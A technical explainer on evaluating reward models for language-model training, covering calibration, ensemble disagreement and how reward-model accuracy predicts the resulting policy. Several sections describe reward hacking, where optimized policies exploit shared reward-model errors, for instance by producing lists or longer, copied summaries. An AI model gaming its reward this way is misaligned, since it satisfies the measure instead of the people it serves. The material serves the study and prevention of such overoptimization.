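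Some of this correlation may follow from how ECE is calculated. If two models both have an average confidence of 0.9 and accuracies of 80% and 70%, their ECEs are at least 0.10 and 0.20. When overconfident models have similar confidence, the more accurate ones will have lower ECE, even if their confidence is no better at separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. Comparing the models again after fitting a temperature to each would remove much of this effect.

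ECE figures from different studies are often not comparable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2% on RewardBench for its best model, compared with 26.7% for the untuned language model it was built on. Those models rate one response at a time, and the figures measure how well their probabilities for "bad", "normal" and "good" are calibrated. A low value shows that the model can judge quality on an absolute scale, but not that its probability for a pair matches how often annotators prefer one response to the other.

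### Calibration to the average annotator

Calibration depends on whose preferences the labels record. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, a reward model calibrated to individual annotators should give it a probability of 0.70. A majority vote of five of those annotators would choose it 84% of the time. The same model would look underconfident if tested against majority votes, and a temperature fitted to correct this would make it overconfident about any single person's choice.

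An accurate average can also hide large errors for particular groups. Thies and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather. If it rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other, the forecasts are right on average but wrong for each kind. Similarly, a reward model could assign a probability of 0.70 to a set of coding and advice pairs but be right on 60% of the coding pairs and 80% of the advice pairs. A trainer can detect these errors by drawing a separate reliability diagram for each domain. A better model could correct them, because the prompt shows each pair's domain.

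Disagreement between groups of annotators is harder to fix. Suppose half the annotators want concise answers and choose the shorter response 95% of the time, while the other half choose it 45% of the time. A predicted probability of 0.70 is right for an annotator drawn at random and would give an overall ECE of zero, but it is 25 points too low for the first group and 25 points too high for the second. A model that gives each response the same score for everyone can't match both groups.

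To check whether calibration differs between groups of annotators, the trainer needs to know who gave each label and compute calibration for each group separately. Thies and colleagues describe how Halpern and others (2025) train several reward functions together, so that the share of functions scoring a response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This represents how divided people are, but a developer still has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

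"Calibrated" can also mean something unrelated to annotators. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's *calibrated reward* as the probability that it outscores a random response from the starting policy to the same prompt, with ties counting as half. A response that outscores 90 of 100 such samples has a calibrated reward of about 0.9. Converting scores to ranks makes them easier to compare across prompts, and the paper reports that it reduced the policy's exploitation of the reward model. But the calculation uses no human labels, so even a reward model that ranked every response backwards would have calibrated rewards in this sense.

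### Responses from a new distribution

A reliability diagram describes only the pairs in the test set, and a temperature fitted on one set of responses may be wrong for another. If a policy starts to write much longer answers and the reward model's margins grow with length, the reward model's confidence will rise even if its accuracy doesn't. It might then be right on only 65% of the pairs where its scaled confidence is 0.81. Dividing by the old T cannot correct this, because T was fitted on data without such answers.

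How much calibration suffers depends on how different the new responses are. Gleave and Irving also tested their models on 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles and judged them well calibrated overall. That was a mild change, since the task was still summarization and the largest model was about as accurate on news as on Reddit posts. Shen and colleagues measured their ECE of 0.183 after a larger change, from UltraFeedback to RewardBench. Without a matching figure for UltraFeedback, we can't tell how much of that error the change caused.

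The remedy is to label fresh pairs from the current policy, draw a new reliability diagram and refit T. Comparing the model's average confidence with its accuracy on the fresh pairs also helps to explain a drop in accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 65% to 58%. If average confidence, scaled with the old T, falls by the same amount, the model is probably less confident because the new pairs are harder, which is appropriate when two responses are close in quality. If average confidence stays at 65%, the model has become overconfident on the responses it will score in the next round of training.

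## Using disagreement among several reward models

A reward model may give a pair a probability of 0.5 because annotators are split on such pairs, or because it has seen too few similar pairs to learn which response they prefer. A trainer can often tell these cases apart by training several reward models (an *ensemble*) and measuring how much their margins differ. But this *ensemble disagreement* can't reveal a mistake that every member makes.

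### Noisy labels and too little data

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels. If annotators are split 60 to 40 on a pair, no model can predict the next label with more than 60% accuracy, however much data it is trained on. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data, and more comparisons can reduce it.

The table shows three pairs scored by five reward models. Measuring disagreement doesn't require a label, so here the margin is the score for response A minus the score for response B.

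| Pair | Five margins | Standard deviation | Average probability for A | Label noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, 0, −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.249 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2, −2, 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 1.77 | 0.50 | 0.152 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.0002 |

The last two columns divide up the uncertainty about one annotator's choice. If p is a model's probability that the annotator prefers A, then

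(average p) × (1 − average p) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

The average of p(1 − p) is the models' estimate of the label noise, and the variance of p measures how much they disagree. *RewardUQ* gives this formula and a similar one based on entropy.

On pair 1, all five models predict a toss-up, so another label would probably improve them little. On pair 2, the average is also 0.50, but the models disagree, and a label would show which of them are wrong. On pair 3, they all confidently prefer A. If most annotators prefer B, all five models are wrong, but their margins have the same spread as on pair 1. We can't tell from the margins alone whether the models are all wrong or all right on this pair.

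The estimate of label noise can be wrong for the same reason. If 84% of annotators prefer A on pair 1, all five models fail to capture something that people notice, and the formula includes this shared error in its estimate of noise.

### Why to compare margins

Each reward model can have its own arbitrary offset for every prompt, so raw scores from different models can be far apart even when the margins between responses are identical.

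Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured both kinds of spread. They trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and used them to score the pairs in RewardBench from 1 to 20. The table shows the variance across the ten models, averaged over the pairs in each category.

| Category | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the margin |
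|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The reward models disagree least on chat when disagreement is measured by raw scores, but most when it is measured by margins. If the errors in the two responses' scores were independent, the variance of the margin would be about twice that of a single score. On reasoning, it is about a fiftieth of a single score's variance, so nearly all the variation in raw scores there affects both responses equally.

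The ten models are single linear layers on top of the same frozen Gemma 2B network, which probably explains the pattern. Training changes such a layer only along the differences between the two responses' feature vectors, so any part of the random starting weights that raises both scores equally stays in place. The figure for reasoning could be low even if the models are inaccurate, because if the frozen network represents the two responses almost identically, every margin will be small and so will the spread.

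Reinforcement learning scores one response at a time, so it can't use margins directly. One solution is to subtract each model's score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt before comparing models. Another is to train with the centering penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used, which *RewardUQ* calls crucial and often overlooked.

### Ways to build an ensemble

Members that share less tend to make more varied mistakes, but they also cost more to train and run.

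| What varies | Cost | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | Very high, since each member needs its own language model | Highest |
| Fine-tuning seed | High, with one full fine-tuning run per member | Limited by the shared pretraining |
| Training comparisons, by resampling | Similar to fine-tuning seeds | Perhaps slightly higher than seeds alone |
| Adapters, which are small sets of added weights throughout the network | Moderate, since members share the main network | Moderate |
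| Small heads on a frozen network | Low, since the network processes each response once | Low, because every head uses the same features |
| Dropout, which randomly switches off internal features | Low, with one trained model | Depends on where and how much is switched off |
| Weights of a Bayesian last layer | Low, with one trained model | Covers uncertainty in the last layer only |

Experiments support the ordering of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, but much of the rest of the ordering is inferred from what the reward models in each ensemble share. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes another way of combining reward models, reports that an earlier comparison found adapters more effective than linear heads against reward hacking (also called overoptimization).

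Resampling means that each ensemble member learns from less of the data. Gleave and Irving randomly gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 for each member, so each member learned from about half the data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained every member on all the data because smaller samples gave a higher validation loss.

A Bayesian last layer has no separate members. If the network turns a response into a feature vector z, the score is θ · z, and the method estimates how uncertain the weights θ are. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the matrix

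H = λI + sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over the training comparisons

records which differences between preferred and rejected responses the data covered. The uncertainty in the margin between responses A and B is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference between their feature vectors. With λ = 1, a difference of length 1 in a direction that no comparison covered has an uncertainty of 1. If 99 comparisons had differed by exactly that amount in that direction, the uncertainty would be 0.1. This approach can flag unfamiliar responses, but only if the network's features distinguish them from familiar ones.

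### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving wanted to use disagreement for *active learning*, which means choosing the most informative pairs for people to label. They took an existing set of labelled comparisons between summaries and hid the labels. At each step, their method drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the pair that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels.

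Choosing the pair with the most disagreement did not clearly beat choosing at random. Neither did choosing the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.5, or the pair with the response that a randomly chosen reward model scored highest. Probabilities near 0.5 are a poor guide because they favour pairs on which annotators are split, and labels on those pairs are mostly noise.

Active learning could have failed even if disagreement predicted error well, for instance because all the pairs were about equally informative. Testing disagreement directly required true preference probabilities, so the researchers trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated it as an oracle. They sampled new labels from its predicted probabilities and trained an ensemble on a subset of these labels. For each test pair, they measured the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predicted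 probabilities and the oracle's, and its disagreement as the variance of its members' probabilities.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose slowly as the ensemble grew, from 0.25 with three members to a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised it slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the relationship between the two rankings is roughly normal, a correlation of 0.36 means that checking the tenth of pairs with the most disagreement would find about 25% of the pairs in the top tenth for error, compared with 10% for random selection.

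Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning stays close to that model, which lets it work with little data but also limits how much the members can differ. Their test covered only summarization, so disagreement may be more useful on more varied tasks. But the oracle was itself a reward model, and any mistake it shared with the ensemble didn't count as an error, so the true correlation with human preferences could be lower.

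*RewardUQ* compares four cheaper methods: small heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer. It gives each response a range of plausible scores and calls a prediction confident if the two ranges don't overlap. Its ranking score rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. For example, if a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 40 of them confidently, and is confident on 2 of its 20 mistakes, it scores

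40/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 2/(20 + 0.2 × 80) ≈ 0.42.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but trailed the small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the method. Models that started from Skywork reward models, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, usually did better than those that started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models. The gap was widest for the small heads and the Bayesian layer, which can't change the features they receive. Increasing model size improved the ranking score by less and less, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

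These results are useful for choosing a starting model, but they are weaker evidence of how well each method detects mistakes. The ranking score also rises with accuracy, and a model trained on 26 million extra pairs should be more accurate. Members that all start from the same reward model also inherit the same biases. The comparison uses only RewardBench, so it doesn't test whether a policy trained against these models would exploit those biases.

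### Optimizing a policy against an ensemble

An ensemble can also supply the reward for training a policy or for best-of-n sampling. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose five comparable models give one response scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all five give a second response 1.5. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5. The second has the higher minimum, 1.5 to −2, and also the higher score after the variance penalty, 1.5 to 0 if the variance is multiplied by 0.5.

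Their experiment used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the gold labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, best-of-n sampling using an ensemble and up to 12,500 samples reached a gold score about 30% higher than the average single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented overoptimization in both cases, but taking the mean didn't when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single model needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered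 the final gold score.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in score, which depend on where the scale's zero lies. With noisy labels, the best-of-n responses chosen by an ensemble with the variance penalty beat those chosen by single models 58% of the time with the 44-million-parameter proxies and 74% of the time with the largest proxies. Most of the benefit came from the first four or five ensemble members.

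Individual models also varied in ways their validation losses didn't predict. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't lead to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while others with lower losses did.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and compared ensembles with different pretraining seeds to ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy with these frequencies:

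- 85.3% for the average single model
- 87.3% for five fine-tuning seeds
- 90.0% for five pretraining seeds

In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. The judge model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, detected more overoptimization.

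Even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds failed in ways that were visible in the policy's outputs. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists, and the same happened with three of the ensemble's five members when each was used alone. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

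### Errors that every member shares

A simple model of the error explains why ensembles help in both studies but don't solve the problem. Suppose each member's error on a response is b + e, where b is the same for every member and e is independent for each. If both have a standard deviation of 1, a single member's error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Averaging five members reduces it to √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 1.10, and adding more members can't bring it below 1. The disagreement between members depends only on e, so it stays the same however large b is. Optimizing a policy against the ensemble's score can therefore favor responses with a large b.

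The two studies differ in how much of b they could detect. Because Coste and colleagues used a gold model, a systematic bias in the labels couldn't count as an error. The noise they added was random, and its effects probably differed more between ensemble members than the effects of a bias shared by annotators would. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and looked for specific changes in the outputs that no reward model had flagged. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to exploit any remaining errors.

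Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy into that region, where all the ensemble members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The lists are an example, because the preference data gave little reason to favour them.

Banerjee and colleagues found much less benefit from the variance penalty. They used 20 linear heads on a shared Llama network and judged the policies with a gold reward model. Across five limits on how far a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy could move, the probability that the policy ended up worse than its starting point was 28% to 64% with ordinary training and 27% to 62% with the variance penalty. Their own method, which subtracts a weighted average score for the prompt and divides the result by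 the variance, reduced the probability to 5% to 7%. It helped much less on a smaller Pythia policy.

These probabilities measure how often a policy got worse, but not how much it improved. The method also estimates each response's variance separately, ignoring the correlations between responses that a shared offset in raw scores inevitably creates. Still, the results suggest that how a trainer uses disagreement can matter as much as how well the ensemble measures it.

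### Tracking disagreement and choosing what to label

A trainer should measure disagreement separately on fixed held-out pairs and on fresh responses from the policy. Disagreement on the fixed pairs shows whether the reward models are converging as they train or as the trainer adds data, while disagreement on fresh responses shows whether the policy has started producing responses whose scores the training data doesn't determine. If the trainer combines the two measurements, a fall on the fixed pairs could hide a rise on fresh responses.

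The reward models don't change during policy training, so their disagreement on the fixed pairs is a constant baseline. If two randomly chosen members rank 14% of those pairs differently, but the figure for fresh pairs climbs from 15% to 27%, the members may increasingly disagree about what the policy writes. The policy's responses may also have become so similar in quality that small differences between the models can reverse a ranking. The spread of the members' margins distinguishes the two explanations, since it stays small on near-ties and grows with real disagreement. The margins need a common scale, because doubling every score also doubles the spread.

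Eisenstein and colleagues tracked disagreement among reward models on Reddit summaries. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five responses per prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

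Disagreement becomes less reliable once the policy is trained to avoid it. When Coste and colleagues optimized the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. When they also penalized variance, it grew to only about 1.2 times. The penalty also improved the gold scores, but a trainer without a gold model couldn't tell whether the lower variance meant that the policy was avoiding errors or that it had found errors all the members shared. Keeping at least one reward model out of the training reward is safer because it can serve as a separate check.

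For deciding what to label, the spread of predicted probabilities is more useful than the spread of margins. If five models give margins of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the margins vary widely, but every model gives the same response a probability above 0.98 of being preferred, so a label will probably only confirm what they predict. The spread of margins still matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects the policy.

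Given the weak correlation that Gleave and Irving found, a trainer shouldn't spend the whole labelling budget on disagreement. A sensible plan divides fresh pairs into three groups:

- **High disagreement.** These labels are the most likely to correct some of the members.
- **Confident agreement.** These labels can expose shared errors. If the members give their preferred responses an average probability of 0.88 but annotators choose those responses only 60% of the time, the ensemble is confidently wrong on many of these pairs. With 200 independent labels, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so chance couldn't explain the gap.
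- **A random sample.** These labels give an unbiased estimate of accuracy on fresh pairs, which the other two groups can't provide.

The trainer can then build two reward models, one with the labels for high-disagreement pairs added and the other with the same number of labels for randomly chosen pairs. If the first model is no more accurate on a separate test set, choosing pairs by disagreement isn't worth the effort.

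### When agreement shows convergence

If reward models fine-tuned with different seeds agree on held-out pairs, their predictions depend mostly on the data and the pretrained model, with little effect from the random parts of fine-tuning. However, both the data and the pretrained model could be biased in ways that affect every seed.

Agreement between checkpoints from one run is weaker evidence than agreement between models from separate runs. The checkpoints share starting weights and data order, and the learning rate is often close to zero by the end of training, so two late checkpoints may agree only because the parameters barely changed between them.

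A better test of convergence is to train reward models on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons, with several seeds at each size. If the seeds agree and their predictions barely change between half and all of the data, more comparisons of the same kind probably won't help. If the seeds agree at each size but their predictions still change from one size to the next, the models haven't converged.

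To look for a bias that all the members share, the trainer has to change something they have in common, such as the pretrained model, the group of annotators or the source of the responses. For example, if five models trained with different seeds all favour lists and a model trained on labels from different annotators doesn't, the original annotators may have caused the preference. If models from different pretraining runs also favour lists, the pretraining seed isn't the cause, but the labels or the pretraining corpus could still be. New human comparisons between list and prose versions of the same answers would show whether people share the preference.

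## How well these measures predict the policy that results

Trainers measure accuracy, calibration and disagreement mainly to predict how good a policy will be after it is optimized against the reward model. If a reward model's errors were purely random, accuracy would be enough to predict this. In experiments, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's quality has ranged from 0.87 to below zero, depending on which reward models the researchers compared and how they optimized the policy.

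### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Suppose a response's learned score is its true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are both normally distributed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* analyses this model but solves for the accuracy numerically. A short geometric argument gives an exact formula for it.

Let c be the correlation between learned scores and true rewards. For two random responses, the difference in true reward and the difference in learned score are also normal, with the same correlation c. Rescale both to a standard deviation of 1 and write them as

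true difference = U, learned difference = cU + √(1 − c²)V,

where U and V are independent standard normal variables. Now plot (U, V) as a point on a plane. Its direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle. The true difference changes sign across one line through the origin and the learned difference across another, and the angle between the lines is arccos(c). The reward model ranks the pair wrongly only if the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines. Together they take up arccos(c)/π of the circle, so

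accuracy = 1 − arccos(c)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π.

Under the same model, the true reward accounts for a share c² of the variance in learned scores, so a response that scores g above average has an expected true reward only c²g above average. If a policy raises the learned reward by 10 points, the true reward rises by 10c² points.

| Accuracy | Correlation c | True share of the learned gain, c² |
|---|---|---|
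| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Best-of-n with this reward model achieves a fraction c (the middle column) of the true gain it would achieve with the true reward. At 70% accuracy, only 35% of the learned gain is real, but the policy gets 59% of the improvement available from the same number of samples.

The table assumes that accuracy is measured against the true ranking, but real labels contain random mistakes. Suppose each annotator's judgment also contains independent normal noise, and let q be its correlation with the true difference. Two annotators then agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(q²)/π, and the reward model matches a label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(cq)/π. For InstructGPT, the agreement rate of 72.6% gives q ≈ 0.81, and the reward models' accuracy of 72.4% then gives c ≈ 0.80. The true share of the gain would be about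 0.64, compared with 0.42 if every label were correct. The corrected estimate is too high if annotators share a bias, because it treats anything they agree on as true.

### Where the formula fails

In the normal model, the true share c² is positive for any accuracy above 50%, so optimization always raises the true reward, though more slowly than the learned reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reports cases that contradict this. With one gold reward model, the gold score hardly dropped however hard the researchers optimized against the proxies. With another, it dropped noticeably for nearly every proxy, even though some of these proxies were about as accurate as those in the first case.

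Real errors often depend on the response, as when a reward model favours long answers. They can also be very large but so rare that they hardly affect accuracy. Suppose that one in every 1,000 responses from the starting policy contains a flaw that makes it worthless, and that the reward model scores these responses above all others but ranks everything else perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include one flawed response and one sound one, so the accuracy is 99.8%. By the formula, practically all of the learned gain should be real. But best-of-1,000 will pick a flawed response 63% of the time, because 63% of sets of 1,000 samples contain at least one.

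A KL penalty doesn't rule this out either. A policy can produce the flaw in half of its responses with a KL divergence of only about 2.8 from the starting policy, which is less than best-of-50 sampling can produce.

A reward model that misjudges only one response in a million would have accuracy very close to 100%, yet a policy could still find that response with enough optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* cites a theoretical paper by Fluri and others on the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Training error is an average over the training distribution, so rare responses have little effect on it, while regret depends on the responses that the optimized policy produces.

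Low error gives some protection if the policy stays close enough to its starting point. Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, so the average size of the error on the responses it picks is at most n times the average on the starting policy's responses. A small average error stays fairly small when n = 4, but the limit is usually too loose to be useful when n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning can make a response millions of times more likely, so a trainer would need an extremely low error for a similar guarantee.

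### Reward models that differ only in label noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested how well accuracy predicts results by training ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each was trained on the same data, but with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings.

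They optimized a Llama 3 policy against each reward model in two ways. One was best-of-1,280, and the other was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty. They measured success as a ratio,

gold gain from optimizing the proxy / gold gain from optimizing the gold model.

If the starting policy has a gold score of 0, and optimizing against the gold model raises that score to 2.0 while optimizing against the proxy raises it to 1.4, the ratio is 1.4/2.0 = 0.7. In the normal model, this ratio is exactly c for best-of-n, so accuracy would rank the proxies perfectly, apart from sampling error.

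The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies whose reward models had similar accuracy still had quite different gold scores. The researchers also checked where the policy from the most accurate reward model ranked among the nine. Its reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) averaged 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Choosing a reward model at random would give an average of 0.31.

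Some of the scatter probably comes from the training runs themselves. In a follow-up on the KL penalty, PPO with no penalty gave a rank correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. A moderate penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.67, but the most accurate reward model was then less likely to produce the best policy.

Calibration error (ECE) was only weakly correlated with results, at 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is probably because rescaling every margin changes ECE without changing which response best-of-n selects or, when there is no KL penalty, which policy is optimal in reinforcement learning.

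### Which test comparisons predict best

How well accuracy predicted results depended on the choice of test comparisons, and the best choice depended on how far the optimization moved the policy. For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive when the gold model ranked the preferred response as middling and the rejected one as poor. For PPO, it was most predictive when the preferred response ranked among the best and the rejected one was middling. The researchers explain that PPO moves the policy further, so it depends more on the reward model ranking very good responses correctly.

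Sampling the test responses from the policy itself didn't consistently improve the predictions. For best-of-n, the rank correlation was 0.64 with responses from the Llama 3 policy and 0.75 with RewardBench's original responses, which came from many models. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, respectively. When a trainer collects new comparisons, the quality of the responses in each pair may matter more than which model wrote them.

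Test prompts should resemble the prompts the policy will face. For best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the result, while accuracy on the other categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. PPO showed no such pattern, and the correlation between accuracy on mathematics and PPO's results on mathematics was only 0.15. The researchers suspect that different kinds of prompts affect each other during PPO, because all of them update the same policy. Rewording the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation for PPO but affected it less for best-of-n.

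Testing five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, and more than halved the variation between samples of test responses. Some improvement is unsurprising because five responses make ten pairs, but adding responses usually helped more than adding prompts even when the total number of responses stayed the same. When the researchers instead fixed the number of simulated human comparisons, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit soon faded with a small budget, and made no significant difference for PPO.

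### Human votes on the trained policies

All of these results depend on gold reward models. Frick and colleagues instead asked people to judge the trained policies. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored the responses with nine public reward models. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt, as the preferred one, with a lower-scoring response, as the rejected one. They then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons without sampling new responses during training.

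Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes in six days. The best policy scored 1216 and the original Llama model 1178, so the best policy would win about 55% of votes against the original. Five of the nine policies scored above the original. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, too close to the original to tell apart. One of those four was trained with the largest reward model in the experiment, which had 340 billion parameters.

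Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category, which gives trainers a reason to check the lowest category score as well as the average.

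Some measures that sound similar to accuracy were much worse predictors. One compared each reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots with people's ranking, and it had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies. A reward model can get each chatbot's average quality right while misjudging many individual pairs of responses, and policy training depends on those pairs.

Scores on the original *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the human votes. A Skywork reward model had ranked first on that benchmark, but both Skywork models in this experiment produced policies no better than the original Llama model. The researchers chose popular reward models that scored well on the benchmark, so the negative correlation applies only to models near the top. Small differences in score between strong models can easily reflect how closely each one fits the benchmark.

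With only nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The true correlation is also likely to be lower than 0.77, because the researchers compared 12 metrics across 12 domains, and the best of many measures looks good partly by chance. Using human votes instead of a gold model is still an important advantage, because errors shared by a proxy and a gold model could not have inflated the correlation.

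### When a higher benchmark score stops helping

*RewardBench 2* tested far more reward models, and the results depended heavily on how the reward models were used to improve the policy. For best-of-16, 113 reward models scored responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet been through preference training, on seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result was 0.87. It was this high partly because the reward models varied widely in quality, and it is easier to tell terrible ones from excellent ones than to rank several good ones.

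The researchers also trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data. The DPO policy averaged 60.3.

Reward models that didn't match the training setup were an exception. Some scored high on the benchmark but started from Llama Instruct models instead of Tulu models, and the policies trained against them did significantly worse. The drop was smaller when a reward model had learned only from Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore recommend using the best reward model's training recipe on one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

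The plateau may also hide some failures, because the researchers tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best checkpoint from the whole PPO run. A policy that improved and then got worse was scored at its peak, so the reward models could still differ in how long a policy can train against them before it declines.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses to a prompt more likely if they score above the policy's average for that prompt, and less likely if they score below it. If all the responses get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

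Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the spread of these scores *reward variance*. A trainer can measure it in three steps:

1. Sample several responses to each training prompt from the policy.
2. Compute the variance of their scores separately for each prompt.
3. Average these variances over the prompts.

Pooling scores across prompts would add each prompt's arbitrary offset to the spread. Like ensemble disagreement, reward variance depends on the scale of the scores, so Razin and colleagues normalized their reward models before comparing them.

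They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Suppose one reward model scores four responses 0, 1, 1 and 2, and another, on the same overall scale, scores them 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. Both rank the responses identically, but the first model's scores have 100 times the variance, so the minimum training time with the second is about 4.6 times as long. The same limit applies to how quickly the true reward can rise. Razin and colleagues also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model gives a much higher score to one very good response.

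The experiments tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using ArmoRM as the gold model. The proxies were reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. The experiments also included a version of the gold model that kept its rankings but moved the scores closer together. The table shows some of the reward models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
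|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model itself. After one pass, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

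The negative correlation with accuracy doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because the experiment had only a few reward models, including one designed to be both accurate and slow. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. With proxies, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, and the more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. Reward variance therefore predicts how quickly a policy will learn at first, but is a weak predictor of how good it will eventually become.

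Reward variance also depends on the policy. For example, a reward model that has learned to tell good code from bad can give clearly different scores to the responses of a policy that often writes code, but almost identical scores to those of a policy that rarely does. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. The one with the lowest *RewardBench* score, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in learned reward. It didn't produce the largest increase in gold score because it was inaccurate. Random scores would also have a high variance, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

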